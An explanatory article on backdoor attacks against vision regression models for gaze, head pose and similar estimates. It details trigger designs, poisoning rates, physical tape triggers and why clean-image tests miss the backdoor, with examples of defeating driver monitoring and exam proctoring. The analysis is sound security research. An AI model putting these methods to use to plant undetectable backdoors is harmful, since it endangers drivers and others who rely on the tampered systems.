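# Backdoor attacks on vision models that estimate pose, gaze, age, depth and steering angle

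## What is a backdoor in a vision model that outputs a number?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model. It appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Most research on backdoors deals with classifiers, which pick a label from a fixed list. Many vision models instead output a quantity, such as the direction of a person's gaze, the age of a face, the distance to a wall or the angle for a steering wheel. If such a model has a backdoor, it gives accurate numbers on ordinary images and a wrong number that the attacker chose when the trigger is present.

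A camera in a car can track where the driver is looking and trigger an alarm if the driver looks away from the road for too long. If the gaze model has a backdoor, the alarm may work properly for months, then fail when a driver has a piece of white tape on the face, because the model outputs "looking straight ahead" wherever the eyes are pointed. In *SecureGaze*, Du, Jia and Liu (2025) trained a gaze model with this kind of backdoor and tested it on four people in front of a desktop monitor. They name driver monitoring as an application at risk, but they ran no test in a vehicle.

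### From an image to a number

Regression means predicting a continuous value, where classification means predicting one of several discrete labels. A deep regression model does this with a neural network, and for images the network usually has two parts. The first and far larger part takes in the pixels (a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels comes to 150,528 values) and reduces them, layer by layer, to a feature vector: a list of some hundreds or a few thousand numbers that summarises what in the picture bears on the task. The second part is a single linear layer. For each output it multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

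*y*ⱼ = *w*ⱼ · *h* + *b*ⱼ

Here *h* is the feature vector, *y*ⱼ the *j*-th output, *w*ⱼ the weights for that output and *b*ⱼ the constant. Some models pass the result through one more function, for instance to keep it within a range.

Lathuilière, Mesejo and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Deep Regression*, call this design "vanilla deep regression". They took a network that already classified photographs and replaced its last layer (the softmax, which turns scores into class probabilities) with a linear layer that has one output per dimension of the answer. They then continued training on images labelled with true values, adjusting the weights to reduce the average squared difference between outputs and labels. After more than 1,000 runs on head pose, facial landmarks and body pose, they concluded that a well-tuned general-purpose network can perform almost as well as models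 designed for one task. Engineers who follow this recipe start from somebody else's weights, which is convenient but gives an attacker one way to plant a backdoor.

The tasks differ mainly in how many numbers the last layer produces. Gaze estimation outputs two angles, yaw (side to side) and pitch (up and down). Head pose estimation adds roll, the tilt towards a shoulder. A model that locates body keypoints outputs two pixel coordinates for each joint, so fourteen joints require twenty-eight numbers. Object pose has six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for rotation. Depth estimation assigns a distance to every pixel. Age, crowd size and steering angle are each a single number.

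Some systems for these tasks are not pure regressors. *Deep Ordinal Regression with Label Diversity* (2020) reports that early work on age estimation got better results from classification than from direct regression, and that many later methods use the order of the labels. Lathuilière and colleagues object that training a plain classifier penalizes mistaking a 30-year-old for a 31-year-old as much as mistaking the same person for an 80-year-old. In regression, an error has a size and a direction, and an attacker who plants a backdoor can choose both.

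*Defending Deep Regression Models Against Backdoor Attacks* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains a second consequence of the missing softmax. A classifier outputs the class with the highest score, so a handful of neurons can determine the answer by raising one class above the rest, regardless of the other neurons. In a regression model, every feature enters the weighted sum, so the trigger has to control the feature vector as a whole to bring the output to a chosen value for many different faces. An attacker also has infinitely many possible targets in a gaze model, rather than the fixed list of signs in a street-sign classifier.

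### The definition, and where it comes from

Write *f* for the model, *x* for an image and *y* for the true value that belongs to it. Let *A* be the trigger function, which takes an image and returns the same image with the trigger in it, and let *y*_T be the attacker's target. Du and colleagues then define a backdoored regression model by two conditions:

*f*(*x*) = *y* and *f*(*A*(*x*)) = *y*_T

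The output matches the true value for each clean image but is always *y*_T for triggered images. Both equalities are approximate, because no trained model outputs either value exactly. *A* may paste the same patch onto every image or distort each image differently. In the tape example, *A* is sticking the tape on.

The second condition describes a constant-target attack. An offset attack replaces *y*_T with *y* + *δ*, which shifts the correct answer by a fixed amount. If a driver looks 30° to the left, a constant-target backdoor with a target of 0° makes the model output 0°, while an offset backdoor that adds 10° to the left makes it output 40°.

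*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the backdoor attack for image classification, using a classifier of US street signs that labeled stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a special sticker on them. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists this as the first backdoor poisoning attack in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

Research on backdoors in regression models came later and piecemeal. In *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression*, Li, Kesidis and colleagues (2021) put a backdoor into a model that prices financial derivatives. The model's input is a short list of numbers rather than an image, and the backdoor is a small region of the input space where the model gives wrong prices. They found that the attack works only if correctly labelled samples surround the mislabelled ones, so that the error stays local. A backdoor in an image model can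 also be understood as a region of the input space, but that space has many thousands of dimensions and far more room for a region that no ordinary photograph enters. As late as 2025, *6DAttack* described backdoor attacks on object pose estimation as unexplored before its own experiments.

A thought experiment by Gu and colleagues helps explain how one set of weights can meet both conditions. It places two networks side by side, one that performs the intended task and one that only detects the trigger, with a final layer that overrides the first network's output when the second detects the trigger. An attacker usually cannot deliver this design because the user has specified the architecture. But a large network has spare capacity, and training it on a mixture of correctly labeled clean samples and falsely labeled samples containing the trigger produces weights that do both jobs.

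### Adversarial examples and ordinary poisoning

Backdoor attacks are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that an honestly trained model gets them wrong. An attacker who makes an adversarial example needs no access to training, because the alteration exploits a weakness the model already has. Gu and colleagues compare such weaknesses to bugs in non-malicious software. In a backdoor attack, the attacker creates the weakness and can therefore choose any trigger, including an ordinary-looking one, whereas a sticker computed to fool an honestly trained model must use the pattern the computation produces. But backdoor attacks require more access. According to NIST, they are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. Someone must tamper with the model beforehand, and someone must later put the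 trigger in front of the camera.

Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain possible even if a fix for adversarial examples were found, reasoning that neural networks are meant to recognise properties of an input and treat it specially. In theory, though, backdoors and adversarial examples can overlap. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider backdoors that a tiny change to the input can activate, and point out that each changed input is also an adversarial example that only the holder of a secret key can find.

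Data poisoning, the alteration of part of the training data, is a common way to plant a backdoor, but attackers can also use it to make a model worse at everything, which NIST calls availability poisoning. Early attackers of spam filters sent junk mail full of words from legitimate messages until the filter blocked so much real mail that it was useless. The equivalent for a regression model is to raise its average error across all inputs. NIST notes that standard performance measures usually expose this kind of attack. A backdoor adds errors only on inputs that contain the trigger, so the average error doesn't change.

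### Who controls what

An attacker can get a backdoor into someone else's product by two routes. The first is the training data. Du and colleagues observe in *SecureGaze* that gaze datasets are scarce and laborious to collect, so developers gather images from public collections that nobody has verified. An attacker can contribute to such a collection, adding the trigger to some images and changing their labels to the target. The victim then trains on those images, and the attacker plays no part in the training itself.

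The attacker can instead supply the trained model. Gu and colleagues distinguish between a user who sends a network design and training data to an outside firm and gets trained weights back, and one who downloads a finished model from a public repository and adapts it to a new task. In both cases, the supplier can do almost anything, including altering the data, changing the training procedure and setting weights by hand. But the model must have the architecture the user expects and perform well on the user's own validation images, which the supplier has not seen. Adapting the model afterwards does not reliably remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored US traffic-sign model on Swedish signs, the trigger still reduced accuracy by 25% on average.

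Two of the four attacks that Du and colleagues adapted to regression in 2024 require a modified training procedure. A malicious supplier can use these two, but someone who can only add images to a dataset can't, so results obtained with them are weak evidence about the risk from public data.

The defender in this literature is a person or firm that has received a finished model and wants to know whether to trust it. In both papers by Du and colleagues, the defender has full access to the model's weights and a clean reference set, which is a small collection of correctly labelled images. The defender does not have the poisoned training data, has seen no triggered image, and knows neither the trigger nor the target. In the gaze experiments, the reference set is a tenth of the dataset, drawn at random from the same source as the training images. For MPIIFaceGaze, which has 3,000 images of each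 of fifteen people, that is about 4,500 images. A carmaker could probably assemble a comparable set, but a developer who downloads a gaze model because labelled gaze data is hard to get may well not have one.

### Why a test on clean images misses it

Measuring a model's error on images it has not seen is a natural precaution, but it is nearly useless for detecting a backdoor because the attacker has built the model to pass this check. In Gu and colleagues' account of the attack, the user sets a required accuracy and rejects any model below it, so the attacker's first requirement is good performance on clean images.

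Clean error did not separate backdoored gaze models from a backdoor-free one in a comparison by Du and colleagues. They trained one model without a backdoor and four with, each using a different attack, and measured the average angle between the estimated and true gaze direction on images without a trigger. The error was 2.35° for the model without a backdoor and 1.82°, 2.32°, 2.33° and 2.61° for the backdoored ones. Three of the four backdoored models were slightly more accurate than the backdoor-free model, so a buyer who chose the most accurate of the five would have chosen a backdoored one. These results don't show that backdoors improve a model, because the comparison gives one figure per attack and no spread, and Lathuilière and colleagues warn against reading much into small gaps between single runs.

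*Follow My Eyes* (2026) reports a similar result for a related task, predicting a scanpath, which is the sequence of points on which a viewer's eyes will rest. On a test set of questions about images, the unmodified model scored 0.270 for agreement with human viewers, and the backdoored versions scored between 0.262 and 0.271.

Even a few triggered images in the test set would probably not raise suspicion. Suppose one image in a thousand carried the trigger and the model was wrong by 15° on each, roughly the error Du and colleagues measured on triggered inputs. The average error would rise from 2.35° to 2.36°. To find the backdoor, a tester would have to examine the worst cases individually and distinguish it from the odd failures that every vision model has. This also gives the attacker a reason to choose a rare trigger, such as a strip of tape on the cheek. Ordinary spectacles would be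 inconspicuous in use, but they would appear in any large set of faces, often enough for the errors to show in the average.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, in one setting, even a cleverer set of test inputs would not reveal a backdoor. Their example is a bank that buys a loan classifier from an outside firm. The firm makes the classifier check for a digital signature, a short code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The code is hidden in insignificant digits of the application. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible number of queries will let someone without the key find even one input on which the tampered and original classifiers disagree. For certain simple learning methods, the researchers also construct backdoors that stay hidden from an inspector who has the full description of the model and its training data.

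These proofs are about classifiers, treated formally as having only two possible outputs, and the stronger proof applies to learning methods much simpler than the networks that estimate gaze or depth. They do not show that a backdoor in a vision regression model is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted by poisoning data, as most in the vision literature are, would likely fail their strict standard for undetectability, because earlier work had found statistical traces of poisoning. A defender has to look for these traces in the training data or inside the model, because they do not show up in the error on clean images.

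## How is such an attack built, and how is its success measured?

A gaze model has no list of classes, so an attacker has to choose a number as the target output, and an evaluator has to decide how close the model's output must come to that number for the attack to count as a success. The attacker also needs a rule for relabelling the poisoned training images.

### Choosing the number

Styslavski (2024), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Regression Using the WaNet Method*, writes the rule in a general form. Let *M*(*x*) be the output of a clean model for the image *x*, and let *B*′ be a function that turns this output into the one the attacker wants. The backdoored model *f* should then satisfy

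*f*(*A*(*x*)) ≈ *B*′(*M*(*x*))

where *A* adds the trigger. A constant-target attack has *B*′(*y*) = *y*_T, so every poisoned training image gets the same label. Styslavski's target for a head pose model was a yaw and roll of zero and a pitch of one radian, about 57°. An offset attack has *B*′(*y*) = *y* + *δ*, so each poisoned image gets its own. *6DAttack* uses offsets for object pose, and its attacker also alters the depth maps that accompany the poisoned photographs. The function can take other forms too. The pricing attack by Li and colleagues multiplies the correct answer by 1.5.

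A network may have to learn different things for an offset than for a constant target. Suppose the trigger adds a fixed vector *v* to the feature vector *h* that enters the last layer. Output *j* then changes by *w*ⱼ · *v*, the same amount for every face, which is an offset. For a constant target, the trigger must also cancel whatever *h* contains about the direction of the eyes, which differs from face to face. This argument considers only the last layer, and nobody has measured whether offset attacks are easier to train. The difference matters to a defender because a constant target makes the outputs for many faces cluster around one point, while an offset leaves them as spread out as before. The gaze and head pose experiments described below use constant targets or, in one case, a target range.

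*Manipulating Head Pose Estimation Models* (Gulyás, 2025) uses a range of angles as the target. Its example is software that watches students during an online exam and flags those who look away. An attacker who wants to cheat needs the model to output "facing forward", and a yaw of 3° works as well as −7°. Gulyás therefore counts the attack as successful if the output yaw, pitch and roll are all between −10° and 10°. A model can also have several targets. Du and colleagues trained gaze models with two triggers, each tied to its own gaze direction.

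### Triggers borrowed from classification

Most of the work on adapting known triggers to regression comes from one group of researchers and their students. Lingyu Du, Guohao Lan and colleagues adapted four attacks for their 2024 paper, and students at Delft University of Technology tried some of them again in bachelor theses that Du and Lan supervised.

The simplest trigger is the fixed patch from *BadNets*, which could be used for regression unchanged. Du and colleagues used a red square of 20 by 20 pixels in the bottom right corner, covering less than 1% of a 224 by 224 image. They added it to 5% of the training images and changed the labels of those images to the target.

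SIG, short for signal, changes the brightness of the whole image by a regular pattern. A ramp brightens the picture at one edge and fades towards the other, and a sinusoid lays faint waves over it. Mirinski (2024), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks for Deep Regression Models*, adapted ramp, triangle and sinusoidal signals to head pose. The strength of the trigger is set by its amplitude, the largest change it makes to a pixel on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Surdykowski (2025), in *Full Image Backdoor Attacks on Gaze Estimation Networks*, found that a sinusoid with an amplitude of 1 was enough for a gaze model to learn the backdoor. A smooth random pattern that resembled uneven lighting needed an amplitude of about 20 to work on more than 90% of images. According to Surdykowski, people can spot even weak sinusoidal waves on close inspection, whereas the random pattern is very hard to see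 at amplitudes up to about 40. Patterns that a network learns easily may therefore also be easier for people to notice.

WaNet warps the image instead of adding anything to it. A small grid of random displacements, enlarged smoothly to the size of the image, sets how far each pixel moves, and the result looks like a photograph taken through slightly uneven glass. A model trained this way tends to respond to the traces that any warping leaves, so WaNet also warps some further training images with different random grids and leaves their labels correct. Styslavski trained a head pose model with and without these extra images. Without them, the model gave the attacker's output for 44% of images warped with the wrong grid, and with them for 0.12%. A model can therefore learn a much broader trigger than the one the attacker designed. Van de Meene (2024) notes in *The susceptibility of deep regression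 models to imperceptible backdoor attacks* that the attacker's code warps the images while training runs, so the stored dataset remains clean and the attacker could even publish it.

In the input-aware attack, a second neural network generates a different trigger from each image, and the trigger for one face does not work on another. Like WaNet, this attack requires control of the training procedure.

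"Clean label" attacks needed the most rethinking. In classification, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. Every label stays correct, and a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong. But a gaze dataset has hardly any images whose label is exactly the target direction. Du and colleagues replaced the class with a neighbourhood, made up of all images whose label *y* satisfies

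‖*y* − *y*_T‖ ≤ *r*

for some small distance *r*. They altered half of these images with adversarial perturbations and then added the red square to both halves. Had they put the square on the perturbed half only, the model would have learned the perturbation as its trigger and ignored the square. Finally they changed all the labels in the group to exactly *y*_T. The labels in this version are therefore not clean, although none of them moves by more than *r*.

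Gulyás also tested the attack without changing any labels, and it was much weaker. When every training image in the target range (27% of the dataset) had a ramp added, the model put 54% of triggered test images in that range. When the same ramp was added to 10% of the dataset, chosen regardless of pose and relabelled to zero, the model put all of them there. A likely reason is that the model can already predict correct labels from the face, so learning the trigger would not improve its predictions. A thesis on gaze with nearly the same title as Mirinski's, *Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Regression Models*, also concludes that stealthier corruption of the training set is possible but would need a larger dataset to work well.

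### An earlier attack on a pricing model

The 2021 experiment by Li and colleagues, often cited as a precedent for these attacks, is about financial pricing rather than vision. Their network estimates the price of a "down-and-out" put option, which gives the right to sell an asset at a fixed price but lapses if the market price falls to a set barrier. Its five inputs are the barrier and the sale price (both relative to the current price), the time left, the volatility and the interest rate. The training labels come from an exact but slower pricing program, which Li and colleagues call the oracle. The network is meant to give nearly the same answers faster.

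Li and colleagues rescaled every input to run from 0 to 1 and chose a small box of market conditions as their trigger. The box was 0.1 wide in time, volatility and interest rate, with the barrier and sale price both close to the current price. They added 2,000 or 4,000 samples from inside the box, priced at 1.5 times their true value, to 200,000 correct samples. An attacker would wait until the market came near the box and then push it inside, for instance by placing fake bids that move the volatility.

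Correctly priced samples form a shell around the box that contains the mislabelled ones. A regression network fits a smooth surface, so without a shell, a cluster of inflated prices can also raise the predicted prices next to it. Li and colleagues call the shell necessary, but their results show only that it helps preserve accuracy outside the box. With 2,000 mislabelled samples and no shell, the network priced 97% of test samples in the box at between 1.4 and 1.6 times their true value, but the mean squared error elsewhere rose by 30%, from 0.0307 to 0.0399. Adding a shell of 8,000 samples reduced that error to 0.0315 and left the success rate at 97%.

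Moving the box to a slightly higher volatility removed even that benefit. Without a shell, the attack succeeded on 95% of samples, and the error outside the box was 0.0291, lower than for the unpoisoned network. Adding the same 8,000 shell samples made both figures worse, at 85% and 0.0372. Each setting has only one reported result, so some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs. The results suggest only that a shell sometimes makes the attack harder to notice.

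Their defence searches for places where the network is badly wrong. It starts from training samples with large errors and moves each one, step by step, in the direction that increases the squared difference between the network and the oracle, until it reaches a local peak. A peak surrounded by training samples is suspicious, whereas one in an empty part of the input space is ordinary, since the network had no data to learn from there. In a test with 2,000 mislabelled samples and a shell of 8,000, the search found 15,847 separate peaks. Six had more than 1,000 training samples within a distance of 0.1, and all six lay in or next to the poisoned box. No other peak had more than 500.

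Li and colleagues then deleted the 3,361 training samples around those six peaks. These included 1,823 of the 2,000 mislabelled samples and only 24 that the attacker had not planted. They retrained the network on the remaining samples and the peaks, now correctly priced. The network's mean absolute error inside the box fell from 4.16 to 2.54, which weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. Retraining without the deletion left the error at 4.17. Giving the peaks more weight reduced the error inside the box to about 1, but raised the mean squared error elsewhere by a third.

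Very little of this defence applies to images. It relies on an oracle that returns the right answer for any input, and no program can do that for the gaze direction in an arbitrary photograph. It also counts neighbours within a fixed distance, which is much less informative in the input space of an image model than in five dimensions.

### Four measures

Li and colleagues counted a hit when the price came out at 1.4 to 1.6 times the true value. Some such band is unavoidable if the result is to be a percentage, and the alternative is to report an average distance. Let *D*(*a*, *b*) be the distance between two outputs, for gaze usually the angle between two directions. Four measures then cover nearly all the experiments on faces:

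| Measure | What it compares | How to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | Outputs on clean images and the true values | Mean of *D*(*f*(*x*), *y*) |
| Attack error | Outputs on triggered images and the attacker's target | Mean of *D*(*f*(*A*(*x*)), *y*_T) |
| Triggered-input error | Outputs on triggered images and the true values | Mean of *D*(*f*(*A*(*x*)), *y*) |
| Attack success rate | Outputs on triggered images and the attacker's target | Share with *D*(*f*(*A*(*x*)), *y*_T) ≤ *τ* |

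For an offset attack, *y* + *δ* takes the place of *y*_T. The tolerance *τ* is the experimenter's choice. (Work on object pose also has a distance measure of its own.)

Suppose a model's outputs for four triggered images lie 1°, 2°, 4° and 9° from the target. The attack error is (1 + 2 + 4 + 9) / 4 = 4°. An output counts as a hit if it lies within a chosen tolerance of the target, so these same four outputs give a success rate of 50% at a tolerance of 3°, 75% at 5° and 100% at 10°.

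Success rates measured with different tolerances are not comparable. Styslavski, van de Meene and Surdykowski all use a tolerance of 5°. Gulyás allows 10° in each of three angles, and 15° in one set of experiments, so a head pose that is 9° off in yaw, pitch and roll still counts as a success. An attack that scores 95% under that rule could score well below 95% under Styslavski's. Mirinski divides the range of outputs into bins and scores the model like a classifier, so two nearly identical outputs can fall into different bins.

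Even at the same tolerance, the success rate depends on where the target lies. Van de Meene ran a gaze model without a backdoor on triggered images and found that 11.7% of its outputs were within 5° of the target, because some people in the photographs were already looking roughly that way. In Gulyás's data, about 27% of heads face forward by the ±10° definition, so a reported success rate of 28% in that experiment means the trigger had almost no effect. Gulyás therefore also reports the percentage of images whose output moves from outside the target range to inside it when the trigger appears, which was 4% for the same model and trigger.

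The attack error has the same problem. The predictions of van de Meene's clean model were 11° from the target on average. Styslavski chose a target that few head poses in the dataset are close to, and the predictions of a model that had failed to learn the trigger were 58° away on average. An attack error of 11° would therefore be a complete failure in the first experiment but a substantial effect in the second. Both measures are hard to interpret without a clean model's figure for comparison.

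The attack with the higher success rate can also have the larger attack error. When Surdykowski raised the amplitude of the random pattern from 25 to 30, the success rate rose from 97% to 98%, but so did the attack error, from 1.37° to 1.81°. A few large misses raise the average error a lot but barely change the success rate. Which measure matters depends on the system that uses the output. An alarm with a fixed threshold responds to whether the attack hits or misses, while a steering controller responds to the size of every error.

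Triggered-input error, which Du and colleagues call "defending attack error", is needed mainly to judge defences. Before any defence, it reflects the dataset more than the attack. If a constant-target attack works perfectly, the error equals the average distance between the true values and the target. For a perfect offset attack, it equals the size of the shift. This is why Du and colleagues found nearly the same figure, between 14.4° and 15.9°, for four quite different attacks on one gaze dataset, although the attack errors ranged from 0.72° to 3.25°. The measure becomes informative after a defence, because a repair can push the output away from the attacker's target without bringing it back to the true value. The attack error then rises and the defence looks successful, but only the triggered-input error shows whether the model is usable again.

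### When the model half recognises the trigger

In use, a trigger will often be imperfect because tape peels off or shadows fall across it. A classifier must still output one of its classes, but a regression model can output a value between the correct one and the attacker's target. Whether it does should depend on the loss function, the formula for error that training is designed to minimise. The following argument is based on that formula, not on experimental results.

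Take an image whose true value is *y*, with something in it that might be the trigger. Suppose that, among training images that look like this to the network, a share *q* carried the target label *y*_T and the rest carried the true value. Under squared loss, the best single output *o* minimises

(1 − *q*)(*o* − *y*)² + *q*(*o* − *y*_T)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

*o* = (1 − *q*)*y* + *q* · *y*_T

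which is the conditional mean, the average of the labels given what the network can see. The output slides from the truth to the target as *q* grows. If a driver looks 30° to the left and the target is 0°, the model outputs 22.5° at *q* = 0.25, 15° at *q* = 0.5 and 3° at *q* = 0.9. For an offset attack the same formula gives *y* + *q* · *δ*, a smaller shift.

Under absolute loss, the quantity to minimise is

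(1 − *q*)|*o* − *y*| + *q*|*o* − *y*_T|

Moving *o* one degree from *y* towards *y*_T changes this sum by (1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q*. The sum therefore rises when *q* is below 0.5, which makes *y* the best output, and falls when *q* is above 0.5, which makes *y*_T the best output. The best output is the median of the labels, and it jumps near *q* = 0.5, much as a classifier's answer would. In the example, the driver's predicted gaze would be 30° or 0° and almost never 15°.

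This contrast will be less sharp in real networks. The network's estimate of the true value is also uncertain, so under absolute loss the output can drift a little before it jumps. And *q* is not the same as the strength of the trigger, so if the network goes from barely detecting a pattern to detecting it with high confidence over a narrow range of strengths, the output will look abrupt under squared loss too.

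Several experiments varied the strength of a trigger, but none settles whether a model's output jumps or changes gradually as the trigger gets stronger. Du and colleagues, Gulyás, Surdykowski and van de Meene all trained with absolute loss, so their models should jump. Surdykowski and van de Meene trained a new model for each strength, so their results show how strong a trigger must be for a network to learn it, but little about how a network responds to a fainter version of a trigger it has already learned. Gulyás tested one model at several strengths. After training with a ramp of amplitude 70 on 5% of the images, the model put practically all images with that ramp in the target range, 80% of those with a ramp of 40 and 36% of those with a ramp of 20, when about 27% would be there by chance. These percentages fall gradually as the ramp weakens, but they would also do so if each output jumped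 at a strength that differed from face to face.

*TrojanTO* (2025) reports a similar decline outside vision, in models that choose continuous actions in simulated control tasks. Randomly changing the trigger by up to 5% left the success rate unchanged in one task and lowered it from 98% to 90% in another. The paper suggests that the attack does not fail abruptly because continuous models are smooth, but its evidence is again a success rate, and changes of 5% are small.

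Styslavski's thesis has the only result that gives some information about individual outputs, because it reports both measures for a target far from most heads. With a weak warp, 63% of outputs were within 5° of the target and the attack error was 4.8°. If the other 37% had stayed at the true head pose, about 58° away on average, the attack error would have been at least 21°. Most of those outputs must therefore have moved most of the way to the target. This fits outputs sliding toward the target better than jumping to it, although ordinary imprecision in a barely learned backdoor would look the same, and Styslavski does not name the loss function.

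Gulyás's experiments also show that a trigger can work better when it is stronger in use than in training. A model trained on correctly labelled images with a faint ramp of amplitude 20 gave predictions in the target range for 46% of test images with that ramp and 87% of those with a ramp of amplitude 70. An attacker could keep the pattern faint in the training data and show the camera a more visible one, so an inspector who knows what the trigger looks like in use may still overlook it in the dataset.

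## Can head pose, gaze and age estimates be controlled?

Most of the triggers described so far are changes to the pixels of a stored image, but *SecureGaze* includes a test with a physical trigger, white tape on the face. Du and colleagues trained a gaze model on face images, some of which had a digitally inserted white square and a label of zero yaw and zero pitch, or straight ahead. They tested the model on four people in front of a desktop monitor, with and without the tape. With the tape, the attack error was between 0.98° and 1.71° across participants. Without it, the outputs were between 9.77° and 18.9° from straight ahead.

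The figures without tape measure distance from the attacker's target, not the model's error. Someone looking at different parts of a monitor often looks ten degrees or more away from straight ahead, and an accurate model would output that angle. The figures show how far the tape moved the outputs, but not how accurate the model was for these four people without tape. A backdoor needs that accuracy to stay hidden.

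The model learned the trigger from squares pasted into image files, but real tape also activated the backdoor. This worked even though real tape catches shadows and bends with the cheek. An attacker who wants to poison a public dataset may therefore not need to photograph anyone wearing the trigger.

Four people are enough to show that the attack can work on a live face, but too few to estimate how often it would. If the tape worked on half of all people, it would still work on all four participants in about 6% of such tests. A test at one desk also can't show whether the attack works at night, on someone wearing sunglasses or with the head turned well away from the camera. The participants' gaze was rarely far from the target, so the test doesn't show whether the attack could hide a large eye movement, such as a driver's glance at a phone on the passenger seat.

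### Gaze estimates on stored images

Tests on datasets use many more images. On MPIIFaceGaze, Du and colleagues measured attack errors of 3.25° for the red square from *BadNets*, 3.19° for the input-aware attack, 1.31° for WaNet and 0.72° for their version of the "clean label" attack. The true gaze directions were about 15° from the target on average, so all four attacks moved the outputs most of the way to the target. These models' clean errors, given earlier, were close to that of the model without a backdoor.

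In two of the four cases, the model's output was closer to the attacker's target on triggered images than to the true gaze on clean ones. Hitting a constant target is the easier task, because the network only has to detect the trigger and output the same two numbers every time, while estimating gaze requires measuring small differences in the appearance of the eyes.

These figures come from the group's 2024 paper, and *SecureGaze* repeats them, so the two papers should count as one result on this dataset. The 2025 paper adds a fifth attack and a second dataset, GazeCapture. In further tests in the 2024 paper's appendix, the SIG brightness pattern gave an attack error of 1.83°, and Blend, which mixes a faint second picture into the whole image, gave 2.94°. WaNet's error was 2.82° on a deeper network and 0.42° on MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, so a small network has enough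 spare capacity to hold a backdoor. WaNet's result is also fairly stable, with an average error of 1.51° over ten separately trained models, close to the 1.31° reported for one.

In all these experiments, Du and colleagues assigned images at random to training and testing, so the same fifteen people appear in both. A gaze model usually does better on people it has already seen, which makes the clean errors look lower than they would be for a new user. The trigger is the same for everyone in four of the six attacks and follows one fixed rule in WaNet, so the attack errors probably depend less on who is in the picture, but these tests can't confirm that.

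### The Delft student theses

Much of the remaining evidence comes from at least nine bachelor theses that Du and Lan supervised at Delft between 2023 and 2025. The earliest, *Backdoor Attack on gaze estimation* (Reda, 2023), tried the patch trigger on gaze, and *Invisible Threats* (Bentsnijder, 2024) tried to make such patches imperceptible. The students worked on short projects, mostly with one standard network (ResNet-18) and one training run per setting. Their theses have not gone through peer review at a journal or conference, and they are not independent of the main papers, which their supervisors wrote. They are still useful because the students varied things that Du and colleagues kept fixed. Several students also used the software library PyTorch instead of TensorFlow, so a single programming error is unlikely to explain the results.

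Surdykowski trained 21 gaze-estimation models with sinusoidal triggers of different frequencies and amplitudes, poisoning 10% of the images for each. In all 21, every triggered test image gave an output within 5° of the target, and the attack error never exceeded 0.9°. The effect on clean accuracy is less clear. A model without a backdoor had a clean error of 3.86°. The backdoored models ranged from 3.8° to 5.55°, and 18 of the 21 had a higher error than the clean model. The sinusoid might therefore reduce accuracy somewhat, perhaps because it disturbs the image around the eyes.

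However, two of the 21 models used the same trigger, with a frequency of 50 and an amplitude of 10. Their clean errors were 4.97° and 3.86°. If two runs with the same settings can differ by more than a degree, the clean model may have come from a good run. The attack worked in every run, so the uncertainty is only about how well the backdoor is hidden.

### Head pose

Du and colleagues used two head pose datasets. Biwi has 400 to 900 images of each of 24 people, and Pandora has more than 120,000 cropped images of faces. *SecureGaze* reports attacks on both. In the 2024 paper, Du and colleagues also examined how triggers affect a head pose model internally, using one trained on Biwi. They measured the angle between each image's feature vector and the weights of the last layer. This angle largely determines the output, and on clean images it varies from face to face. The triggers reduced its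 variance to 8% of the clean value for the "clean label" attack and to 0.15% or less for the other three, so the model was discarding nearly everything it had computed about the position of the head.

Styslavski got similarly precise control on Biwi with a warping trigger. With the trigger, 99.8% of outputs were within 5° of the target, a 57° pitch. The attack error was 1.81° and the clean error 1.62°. Styslavski gives no figure for a model trained without an attack, but another model can serve as an approximate baseline. Its warp was so weak that it never learned the backdoor (only 0.16% of outputs were near the target), and its clean error was 1.61°. Learning the backdoor therefore doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy.

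The attack also worked on greyscale images, with a success rate of 100% and an attack error of 1.33°. This matters because some driver-monitoring cameras use infrared light and record no colour. A warp changes only the shapes in an image, so it doesn't depend on colour as a red square does.

On Pandora, Gulyás reports a clean error of 2.74° for an unattacked model and around 6° for the backdoored ones, but the two figures come from different tests. Gulyás tested the unattacked model on randomly chosen images and the backdoored models on every fifth folder of the dataset. Frames from one recording look much alike, so a random split puts near-copies of the training images into the test set and makes the test easier. Without an unattacked model tested on the same folders, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the backdoor. If all of it did, the loss of accuracy would be serious,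 and a buyer who tested the model could notice it.

Another result in the same thesis probably understates the attack. Gulyás measured the error on a "poisoned" validation set, using the attacker's label as the correct answer for triggered images. For the ramp trigger, this error fell from 6.03° when 5% of the training images were poisoned to 3.15° when half were. Gulyás concludes that heavier poisoning strengthens the link between trigger and target. However, 3.15° is exactly half of that model's clean error of 6.30°, and the 4.59° error at a poisoning rate of 25% is three quarters of that model's clean error of 6.11°. All eight results for ramps and sinusoids equal the clean error multiplied by the share of unpoisoned images, to within about 0.01°. Gulyás probably added the trigger to the same share of validation images as training images and left the rest clean. If so, the clean images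 account for almost all the error, and the error on triggered images must have been close to zero even at a poisoning rate of 5%.

The success rates support this reading. With the sinusoid, all triggered images gave outputs in the forward-facing range at every poisoning rate. For about 91% of heads that were actually turned away, the trigger moved the model's estimate into that range. The model had mistakenly placed the other 9% there even without the trigger.

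### How many images the attacker must poison

In *Backdoor attacks on deep regresion models*, Coster (2025) varied the poisoning rate on the Pandora dataset from 50% down to 0.1%. The target output was a head turned 90° to the side. Coster tested three triggers: a green and pink checkerboard of 4 by 4 pixels in the top left corner, a single green pixel in the same corner, and the checkerboard at a random place in each image. An unattacked model had an error of 1.70° on clean images.

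| Share of training images poisoned | Clean error | Attack error, checkerboard in corner | Attack error, single pixel | Attack error, checkerboard at random place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.29° to 2.46° | 0.77° | 0.58° | 1.16° |
| 20% | 1.85° to 1.89° | 0.26° | 0.52° | 0.93° |
| 10% | 1.75° | 0.28° | 0.39° | 1.06° |
| 2% | 1.64° to 1.69° | 0.45° | 0.57° | 0.39° |
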